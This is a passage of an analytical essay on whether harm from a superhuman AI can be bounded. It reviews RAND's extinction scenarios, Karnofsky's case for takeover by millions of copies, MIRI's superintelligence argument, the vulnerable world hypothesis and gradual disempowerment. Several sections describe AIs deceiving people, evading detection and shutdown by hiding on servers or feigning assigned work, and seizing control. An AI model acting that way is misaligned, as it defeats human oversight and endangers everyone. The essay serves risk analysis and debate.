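Press coverage tended to miss the distinction between ordinary warming and deliberate heating. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, for example, lists climate change with nuclear war as an unlikely route to extinction and calls pandemics the bigger threat. That matches the team's findings on ordinary warming but leaves out those on deliberate heating.

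### The four abilities

From the three cases, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep running without humans to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

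The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, but he accepts in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps even by accident. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception.

Four requirements sound much safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they tend to occur together. Suppose that some future system has a one in ten chance of having each ability. If the four chances are independent, the chance that it has all of them is

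1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The four abilities are unlikely to be independent. A system that is very good at planning and research would be better at getting into physical systems, deceiving people and working out how to do without them. In the extreme case, where the abilities always come together, the chance of having all four is one in ten. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a long list of requirements isn't enough to make the danger small.

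The first requirement may also be too strict. The team argued that extinction would not be a plausible result unless an actor intentionally sought it. But an AI could pursue some other aim, know that people would die as a result, and carry on anyway. When humans reached new continents, they presumably did not set out to exterminate the large animals there. The team's best counterargument is that deliberate heating needs years of concealment, which nobody does by mistake. Still, an actor can conceal a plan because of its side effects without aiming for them.

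In a case of misuse, people could supply some of the abilities themselves. A group that wanted everyone dead would already have the objective, and it could give the AI access to equipment and keep the machines running for a while. The Los Angeles Times concludes almost the opposite. It reports that all three threats require human action, and that the people to worry about are those who build and use AI. But the RAND sentence it relies on refers to "an actor", which could be a person or an AI. The column also says the researchers thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with what they wrote about disease and deliberate heating.

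### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, published *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It credited the RAND team with asking what an AI could do rather than what it would want, and with being more nuanced in the full report than in Vermeer's article, but made two main objections.

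One objection is that a superhuman AI need not limit itself to three means of killing. The team gave no reason why an AI would choose nuclear weapons, disease or the climate, so in the Observatory's view they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to derive an upper limit from the study, but it is less fair to the hypothesis, which the team could test only by working through particular scenarios.

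The other objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. Conquerors rarely kill everyone whose territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and then they rule. Once an AI ruled, the Observatory says, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. The attack killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. The share of the population that died was

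1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

which the Observatory rounds to 0.01%. On its account, this was the number of deaths per inhabitant needed for loss of control. A comparable share of today's world population would be about one million people, compared with the eight billion deaths that the RAND team was testing for.

The calculation leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days earlier, had already reached Rotterdam, and was threatening to have other cities bombed. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting. Adding them to the bombing deaths roughly triples the share, to about 0.04%, but that figure still includes only the deaths involved in defeating a country that was already losing.

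Bombing had very different results when no army was nearby. The Hamburg raids of 1943 killed about 40,000 people, or about 0.05% of Germany's population. That is four times the share of the Dutch population killed at Rotterdam, yet Germany fought on for almost two more years. So countries do not give up at a fixed percentage of deaths. The Dutch surrendered because German troops were in a position to occupy the country whatever the Dutch did.

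For the bombing of Rotterdam to apply to an AI, something would have to do what those troops did. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whomever it needed. It admits that this is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Whether an AI could take control in these ways is a large, separate question, and the bombing is poor evidence that it could.

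The German occupation of the Netherlands that followed supports the Observatory better than the bombing does. About 140,000 Jews lived there at the start of the occupation, and the Germans murdered around 102,000 of them. They needed no new weapon because they controlled the country and could use its population records, police and railways. In the comments under the reply, one of its defenders makes the same point about genocides in general, arguing that whoever already rules a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology.

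Control over people would also weaken the obstacles that the RAND team relied on. In their disease scenario, the AI has to finish quickly because the people who maintain its power supply are dying. An AI that ruled people could have them run the power stations until it had built their replacements. It would no longer need to hide, and isolated communities would have nobody to warn them.

But the occupation lasted only five years, because the Netherlands had powerful allies whom Germany could not defeat. An AI that controlled one country would face the same difficulty. For the Observatory's argument to hold fully, the AI would have to control the whole world, or at least everyone strong enough to remove it.

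### Whether critics must name a workable plan

Some readers of the reply were unconvinced. One wrote that it is impossible to reason as a superhuman AI would, but that even such an AI would have only a limited set of tools. The commenter concluded that critics of the RAND study should begin by describing a strategy that would work. The same commenter thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question by bringing in loss of control, since the RAND team had deliberately considered only techniques for causing extinction.

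This complaint is common even among people who take the danger seriously. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the dominant account of the risk avoids specific scenarios, meaning descriptions of how AIs would kill people rather than more detail about how AI might become superintelligent.

If someone says that AI will probably kill everyone, it is reasonable to ask how. If they can't describe a single way that holds up to scrutiny, they should lower their estimate. But someone who only denies that an upper limit exists doesn't need to describe how an AI would do it. Almost nobody in 1944 could have described an atomic bomb, but a limit based on earlier bombs would still have been wrong. The commenter is right that any AI's tools are limited, but we can't get an upper limit from that without knowing what the tools are.

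The team did not study combinations of the three means in the same depth, but recognised that a capable enemy might use several together. A disease would not have to be as lethal, for example, if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. In the simplest calculation, if one method leaves one person in 1,000 alive and a second independently does the same, the two together leave one in a million, or about 8,200 people.

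The methods probably wouldn't be independent. People who survive a pandemic because they live somewhere remote are also the most likely to escape bombs, so the real number of survivors could be much higher than 8,200. But survivors of a collapse would be less able to withstand whatever came next, as the RAND team acknowledged. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today, and a few thousand hungry people would be in far more danger from such an event than eight billion with working farms and hospitals. Limiting the harm from each method separately therefore doesn't limit the harm from all of them together.

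Another comment under the Observatory's reply suggests asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. The three RAND cases give different answers. The nuclear case leaves some survivors, though the number is unknown. The disease case might leave hundreds of thousands or none, and deliberate heating, if anyone managed it, would leave none. Vermeer concludes in Scientific American that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The evidence supports this for each means taken alone, provided that "hard" refers to the difficulty of the task and not to a limit on the harm.

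### A ranking that puts the unknown last

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, drew up a different list for The Conversation in September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation. His article, which also appeared as CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, ranks five scenarios from the least probable to the most:

1. The AI uses some means that people can't imagine.
2. It pursues a badly specified goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and uses up the planet in the process.
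3. It makes and releases a biological weapon.
4. It starts a nuclear war, or causes one by giving the military false information.
5. People destroy themselves after AI has taken their jobs, filled the news with falsehoods and divided their politics.

Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026) reprints the same list in the same order but numbers it from five down to one.

Walsh ranks nuclear war above disease, while the RAND team found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction and could not rule out disease. They seem to be answering different questions. Walsh thinks the remaining nuclear weapons could perhaps kill half of humanity, mostly through famine, so he can't mean that AI would kill all humans through nuclear war. His order makes more sense as a ranking of how likely AI is to set off each disaster. Nuclear war has nearly begun by mistake several times,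 as he points out, but nobody has come close to releasing a disease that could kill everyone.

His reassurance about disease is also weaker than the RAND team's. He says viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, and notes that COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity and the Black Death more than a third of Europe's people. These figures are for natural diseases, and as with wars, the worst on record is not an upper limit. The RAND team thought people could probably design something far more lethal, and based their doubts on the difficulty of reaching isolated survivors.

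The scenario that Walsh considers most likely would do worst in the RAND test. Job losses and broken politics might cause terrible suffering, but he doesn't explain how they would kill the last few thousand people. He could still be right to worry about them. But a list ordered by probability can put the smallest harms at the top, so we can't use it to judge how bad the worst case is.

Walsh gives the lowest rank to the scenario that matters most for an upper limit, in which an AI uses means that nobody has thought of. He doubts it because it is vague and because superintelligence may still be some distance away. The second reason counts just as much against the paperclip scenario, which also needs a superintelligence. And a scenario can be vague because it is far-fetched or because people don't yet know enough to describe it. A team trying the RAND exercise in 1925 would have had no nuclear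 weapons to consider, no diseases designed in a laboratory, and none of the industrial production that the deliberate-heating case depends on.

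## Harms that the comparison with weapons leaves out

The RAND team tested whether an AI could kill everyone by means that people already know. A superhuman general AI might also do harm in four ways that no gun or bomb does by itself, all of them speculative. It might take control of the world, invent worse weapons, leave people alive but permanently powerless, or help to create a future that some writers consider worse than extinction.

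### Takeover by many copies of an ordinary mind

People who imagine an AI defeating humanity usually picture one brilliant machine. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, that it wouldn't have to be brilliant. By "defeat" he means that people are all killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. His argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
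2. Training this AI takes vastly more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained it can run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies work together to overthrow humanity.
4. A population that large and skilled could earn money, recruit human allies, move some of its copies to servers that nobody can shut down, and build or seize weapons.

If all four hold, the copies could defeat everyone else combined.

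The number of copies comes from a short calculation. Engineers count computing work in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The training budget would then pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of running time, or 300 million copies working for a year. That is over 100 times as many people as the United States armed forces have, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and they describe an AI that arrives around 2036.

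We can redo the calculation with hardware that already exists. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. It used about 480,000 of them to run models, enough for 10^25 FLOP a day. At Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP per second per copy, those chips could run about 1.2 million copies. If OpenAI stopped all training and experiments, it could run about 2.7 million.

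That is roughly a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, but computing power for running AI is multiplying by about 2.5 each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. At that rate, one company would go from 2.7 million copies to 300 million in about five years. All the world's AI chips together would already come closer to Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global total at around 20 million H100s, which could run about 50 million copies if every chip did nothing else.

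All these numbers depend on a guess of 10^14 FLOP per second for a human-level AI, because nobody knows how much computing one would need. Denain and colleagues therefore tried another method, based on tokens. They estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If people think at 380 words a minute, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million "digital workers". But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a similar number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world rather than OpenAI alone.

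Epoch AI also stresses that these workers can do only some of what people do, so premise 1 is not yet true. Even if it were, today's hardware could not run 300 million copies. But premise 2 doesn't look absurd for the 2030s.

Critics have more reason to doubt premise 3. Copies that belong to rival companies and governments might have different goals, and people could use some of them to guard against others. Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power is a good reply to many horror stories about new military technology. He thinks this reply fails if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, but he assumes both conditions for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons to other posts.

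Doubts about whether AIs would cooperate against people make a takeover seem less likely, but they would support an upper limit on harm only if we knew that AIs could not cooperate.

Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because the copies would run on servers and people could cut the power. Karnofsky replies that AIs could rent property through human allies, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions have them too and still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. He calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown necessarily speculative.

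### Takeover by a superior mind

The older argument relies on an AI's superior abilities rather than on the number of AIs. Cold Takes summarises the version in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI has "cognitive superpowers". The AI could improve its own design, hack software across the world, manipulate people, get rich, develop weapons quickly and cheaply, and avoid attempting a takeover that people might detect in time.

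*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, makes a similar case. It argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. According to the paper, an AI with the wrong goals would be able to remove people and would have reasons to, because they use resources it could use, might build a rival AI, or would be in the way of its construction projects. MIRI asks readers to picture the AI as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed.

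Such a nation, thinking 10,000 times faster than humans, would do about 190 years of thinking in one week. MIRI compares the result to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. It accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. But it expects fast thinkers to find ways around this. Designers of space probes, for example, plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive.

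MIRI also borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, who describes the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than people. The analogy is imperfect because chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, whereas an AI would start with no army and incomplete information. Some researchers doubt that intelligence alone could make up for these disadvantages. MIRI lists overreliance on analogies among the common mistakes about AI, and this warning applies to comparisons with chess as well as with guns.

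On LessWrong, critics of MIRI's essay *The Problem* mostly disputed its account of how quickly AI would surpass people. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One commenter replied that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics and essay writing, and a contributor to the essay agreed that the passage was hyperbolic. The commenter argued that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years before superhuman ones, people can study them and use them for safety work. He thought three years of this would make a takeover about three times less likely.

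A defender of the essay replied by comparing AI to a dragon. However long you spend raising it while it is small, you have to be right about its behaviour the first time it is strong enough to burn down the city. The critic accepted that no test removes all the risk, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Experience with weaker systems is useful if the stronger ones are similar in the ways that matter, and the dragon comparison doesn't show that they won't be.

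This objection applies less to Karnofsky's argument, because it concerns AIs of merely human ability. But even if the critic is right and the risk is three times smaller, the possible harm is the same. The two arguments also differ on the death toll. MIRI expects everyone to die, while Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes the containment of humans, which might kill few people or none.

### Weapons that nobody has invented yet

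In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, who then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if the atomic bomb had been easy to make from just a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard would have had to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without giving them a reason, and the reason would have spread the secret. Governments might have closed physics departments, but people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, states might have banned glass and searched homes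 for batteries once a few cities had been destroyed. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns whenever people rebuild. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it by default. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which

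- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts,
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that require countries to cooperate, and
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, slightly more than the billion deaths Gates spoke of. Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

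A simple product shows why ease of use matters as much as destructive power:

expected attackers = people able to build the weapon × share of them willing to use it

Suppose one person in 10 million would destroy a city if they could. If only 10,000 specialists have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.001, so there are probably none. If 100 million people have it, the expected number is 10, even though people are no more malicious and the weapon is no more powerful.

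AI could add to the danger by inventing new weapons or by making known ones easier to build. How much easier depends on how much of a weapon's cost is expertise. If a weapon costs 100 units to develop and 90 of them pay for expertise, an AI that makes expertise ten times cheaper cuts the cost to 10 + 9 = 19. If only 10 units pay for expertise, the cost falls to 90 + 1 = 91. Nuclear weapons are closer to the second case, because they need scarce material and heavy industry. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are closer to the first. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and tried to develop biological weapons, but it failed largely because its members didn't understand what they were working with. In 1995 it killed about a dozen people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon, which also fell far short of what it had intended.

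New weapons might also arrive too quickly for people to adjust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technology in under a decade. It illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. On that timescale, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The new dangers the paper lists include biological weapons, swarms of drones and technologies nobody has yet anticipated. Progress would be slower, the paper says, in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

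The economist Robin Hanson asks for evidence that small groups can do more and more damage through guns, germs, hacking and other means. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people in technology believe this, but he has never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who found that rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar by one index, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

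Kelly's claim has some support. In 2003 a man set fire to a subway train in the South Korean city of Daegu, killing 192 people, nearly three times as many as died at Utøya, and people already had fire 2,000 years ago. Hanson is right that those who see a growing danger from small groups should be able to show it in the figures. But the lack of a trend reflects only past tools, none of which could supply the knowledge of a large support team. It is a reason to doubt that progress in general makes individuals more dangerous, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a superhuman general AI would.

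Another objection is that inventors don't draw blindly from an urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to how a car mechanic works, without knowing every part in detail but with a good idea of what the parts do and which tend to fail.

A complete map of what people could build would be very useful to anyone who wants an upper limit, because it would show the worst possible weapon. Ćirković admits that we are far from having such a map, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who call it impossible. He mentions several experts who wrongly declared a technology out of reach. But those experts were also trying to predict what people could build, so their mistakes count against the reliability of maps too.

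### Power in the hands of a few

People can lose their influence over the future without anyone killing them in large numbers. The quickest way would be for a small group to seize power with AI that obeys it perfectly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "human takeover" and treats it as a separate danger from takeover by AI. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Every ruler so far has needed large numbers of people to fight, police, administer and pay taxes, and those people could refuse, rebel or leave.
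2. AI could do most of that work.
3. A group that controlled the AI could therefore rule without the consent of anyone else.
4. If the group also had no foreign rivals and could detect all opposition, nothing would be left to end its rule.

Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes what he calls "expansionist stable totalitarianism". In some of his scenarios, a regime wins by conquest or spreads through persuasion and surveillance. In another, a government begins surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI and never gives it up. Bostrom's remedy for easily made weapons, which includes real-time surveillance of the whole world, could have the same result. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so it might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation.

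Martin rates the severity of this outcome as moderate to high and its plausibility as low. Totalitarian states are rare, and he thinks a slight increase in authoritarianism, which would not be an existential catastrophe, is more likely. Premise 4 is the hardest to satisfy, because the group would have to defeat or absorb every rival that has its own advanced AI. No regime has ever ruled the world, but all past regimes depended on people.

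### Gradual displacement

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. About 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. For example, you can buy a coffee because thousands of people earn a living by supplying it, and you can pay for it because someone needs your work.

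The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role.
2. Firms, governments and individuals that keep people in those roles lose out to those that don't.
3. As the systems stop needing people, they also stop responding to what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little reason to represent its citizens.
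4. Failures in one system weaken the others. If citizens try to use the law to protect their jobs, companies can spend their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion.
5. In the end, people can't command resources or influence events, and they can't reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs and could go extinct. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but no longer decide anything important.

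The second outcome sounds contradictory, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share under human control falls from 100% to 10%. People then control

20 × 10% = 200%

of what they control today, so they are twice as rich. The other 90% goes to purposes that people didn't choose and might not understand. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls.

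I expect a historian's best objection would be that people fight back. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse, and for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people's reactions depend as much on how they interpret events as on the events themselves. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it does, and the path towards catastrophe may branch or reverse.

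This is a serious challenge to premise 5, especially to the word "permanent". It is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues in one respect, because they do discuss resistance and argue that those who resist will lose to those who don't. But they offer no historical case in which people lost influence over every major system at once, and there can't be one, because those systems have always depended on people.

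Jedlička instead thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, and suggests that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. If he is right, gradual displacement is less likely to reach its end, but the harm done along the way could be worse.

Writers who worry about AI disagree on this too. Karnofsky thinks civilisation is robust, since it came through two world wars and enormous social change without seeming close to collapse. He would probably still be working on global poverty if unemployment, unrest and misinformation were the biggest dangers from AI. But he wasn't addressing the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which civilisation thrives and people lose their place in it.

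### Futures that might be worse than extinction

Some writers hold that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a crude formula for how well the future goes:

value = number of beings × years they live × average quality of life per year

Quality of life is above zero if a life is worth living and below zero if it would be better not to live it. After extinction, the number of beings is zero, so the value of the future is zero. If the average quality of life is negative, the value of the future is negative and keeps falling as the number of beings or years grows, so on this view harm has no natural lowest point.

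The formula implies a danger from AI only if we also assume that AI could make a very bad future last and could make it very large. Stable totalitarianism would make it last. Martin describes a scenario in which extreme ideologies spread so effectively that human values change permanently and suffering continues indefinitely. He also mentions conscious AIs that suffer, which could make a bad future very large. If software can suffer, someone could copy it as easily as any other program, and the number of victims might far exceed the number of people who have ever lived.

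Almost every step here is open to dispute. Nobody knows whether software can be conscious. Many people in terrible conditions still want to live, which suggests that a harsh future would not necessarily be worse than none. Some philosophers reject adding up the value of lives at all, while others give suffering so much more weight than happiness that even a fairly pleasant future could have negative value overall. Martin gives question marks instead of ratings for his category that includes suffering AIs, partly because the ratings would depend on such assumptions.

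It is also unclear why anyone would create suffering on that scale, though the most plausible reason is indifference. Karnofsky notes that AIs in charge of the world might not try to prevent or avoid suffering, and people already accept a great deal of it in animals when it makes food cheaper. That is enough to show that the outcome isn't absurd, but not to estimate how likely it is.

### Why a death count misses the last two harms

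In one possible future, an AI helps terrorists kill 10 million people, and the world recovers. In a second, nobody dies, but a small group rules everyone else forever. In a third, nobody dies, but most beings alive from then on suffer terribly. Counting only deaths ranks the first future as the worst, although most people would surely prefer it to the third and many would prefer it to the second.

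A proof that no AI could ever kill more than 10 million people would refute MIRI's prediction of extinction, but it would have no bearing on the second and third futures. An AI could also take over without exceeding that limit, since conquerors can gain control of a country while killing a tiny share of its people, as Germany did in the Netherlands.

Counting economic losses as well as deaths still leaves out some harms. Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires either deaths or a long economic collapse, but in relative disempowerment nobody dies and the economy booms. A stricter version of his hypothesis concerns existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent blighting of humanity's potential. This version would count the loss, but it requires a judgment about what humanity could otherwise have achieved, and no weapon's record provides a comparable figure.

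Defenders of the weapon argument can reasonably limit it to deaths, as long as they say so. "AI can do no worse than a nuclear war" then means "AI can kill no more people than a nuclear war". Someone who fears permanent dictatorship can accept that claim and be just as worried as before.

### Whether anyone could test these scenarios

Some critics think these scenarios are too vague to be worth much. Jedlička says the gradual ones lack the social mechanisms that would show where events might turn out differently. Martin acknowledges that his scores for likelihood and severity rest on intuition rather than rigorous evidence. If a scenario fits any course of events, nothing that happens can support it, and the fact that it is frightening is no reason to assign it a high probability.

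But some of the scenarios are less vague than others, and parts of some can be measured. The case for gradual displacement weakens if AI takes over a large share of work while labour's share of income stays near 60%, and strengthens if labour's share falls steadily and voters cannot change course. Researchers could build the data series Hanson asked for, on the harm small groups have done, and keep counting how many AI workers the world's chips could run. Suffering in software is the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed test for it.

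Better measurement would still leave out scenarios that nobody has described. Martin's report draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and a category for anything else. The median probability for "other" was 20%, and the researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

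## Limits that would still bind a superhuman AI

Even if no comparison with weapons can bound the harm, a superhuman general AI would still need equipment, run into events it couldn't foresee, have to wait for experiments to finish, and face people trying to stop it. As with the limits on weapons, some of these obstacles might cap the harm, while others would only delay it or make it less likely.

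### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for such limits in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate *capability*, which is roughly how well a system does its tasks, from *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that its power has to grow with them. In outline, they argue:

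1. Modern people are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors. They can even change the planet's climate.
2. Human biology has barely changed in that time, so the extra power came from knowledge and tools, not from better brains.
3. AI is another tool, and people who use it become more capable too.
4. The right comparison is therefore between AI and people who have AI, and in most work AI alone will have no great advantage over them.
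5. A system gains power only if it gets access to money, machines or important decisions, and people can control that access.

Many people who fear superintelligence doubt step 5. They expect a capable enough AI to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to stop it from gaining power, with methods engineers already know. A company can give each system only the access its job requires, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

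Critics object that step 4 is true almost by definition. If we compare AI with people who have AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. This can hide how little the people contribute. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of one human and one computer, and for some years the best teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that the human adds almost nothing.

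Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess, but they attribute the computer's advantage to its speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Predicting the shapes of proteins looks like a counterexample, because accuracy matters more than speed there, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was far more accurate than any rival method. They could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that made biologists more powerful, as step 3 predicts. That answer works for AlphaFold, which does nothing until a biologist runs it, but a superhuman general AI could run AlphaFold too. If human power comes from tools, an AI that can use existing tools and invent new ones could become powerful in the same way, unless people can keep the tools out of its reach.

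### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that organisations will be cautious about handing over access partly on their earlier work. In it, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most of these still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

There are good reasons to be cautious about using AI where mistakes can hurt people. Epic, which makes software for medical records, sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving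 cars, which took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let them learn from millions of crashes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had no such limit and taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, will set the pace. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys combine very different uses. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its count included software for typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

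They are probably right that few doctors let a chatbot decide. But this doesn't answer the point about bold users, because a limit on the worst case can't rest on average behaviour. If 999 organisations in 1,000 are careful, adoption will look slow, but the harm will depend on the one that isn't careful. AI Futures Project worries mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology best, and have strong reasons to use their newest models immediately.

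Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their argument about slow adoption to forecasts about jobs and the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

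For loss of control, they rely on limits outside the AI. The 2025 guide argues that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, since a better program still doesn't have the password to the bank account. They write that many limits on AI are external "and should be", so the claim is partly a recommendation. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones.

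Narayanan returned to this in September 2026, in a note on a chart of the share of Anthropic's research done by AI. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task for an AI, and he thinks being a bottleneck helps them stay in control. But he adds that they could lose that control if AI self-improvement became fully automated.

Slow adoption makes loss of control less likely and gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm could be. Good evidence that adoption will be slow would be a record of AI companies and armed forces refusing to give powerful systems access until they had been shown to be safe with it, even while a rival was pulling ahead. The experience of hospitals can't show whether companies and armed forces would do this.

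### What nobody can predict

Someone planning to take over the world would find it very useful to know how other people will react. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that elections involve so much chance that the best human forecasters are already close to the smallest possible error.

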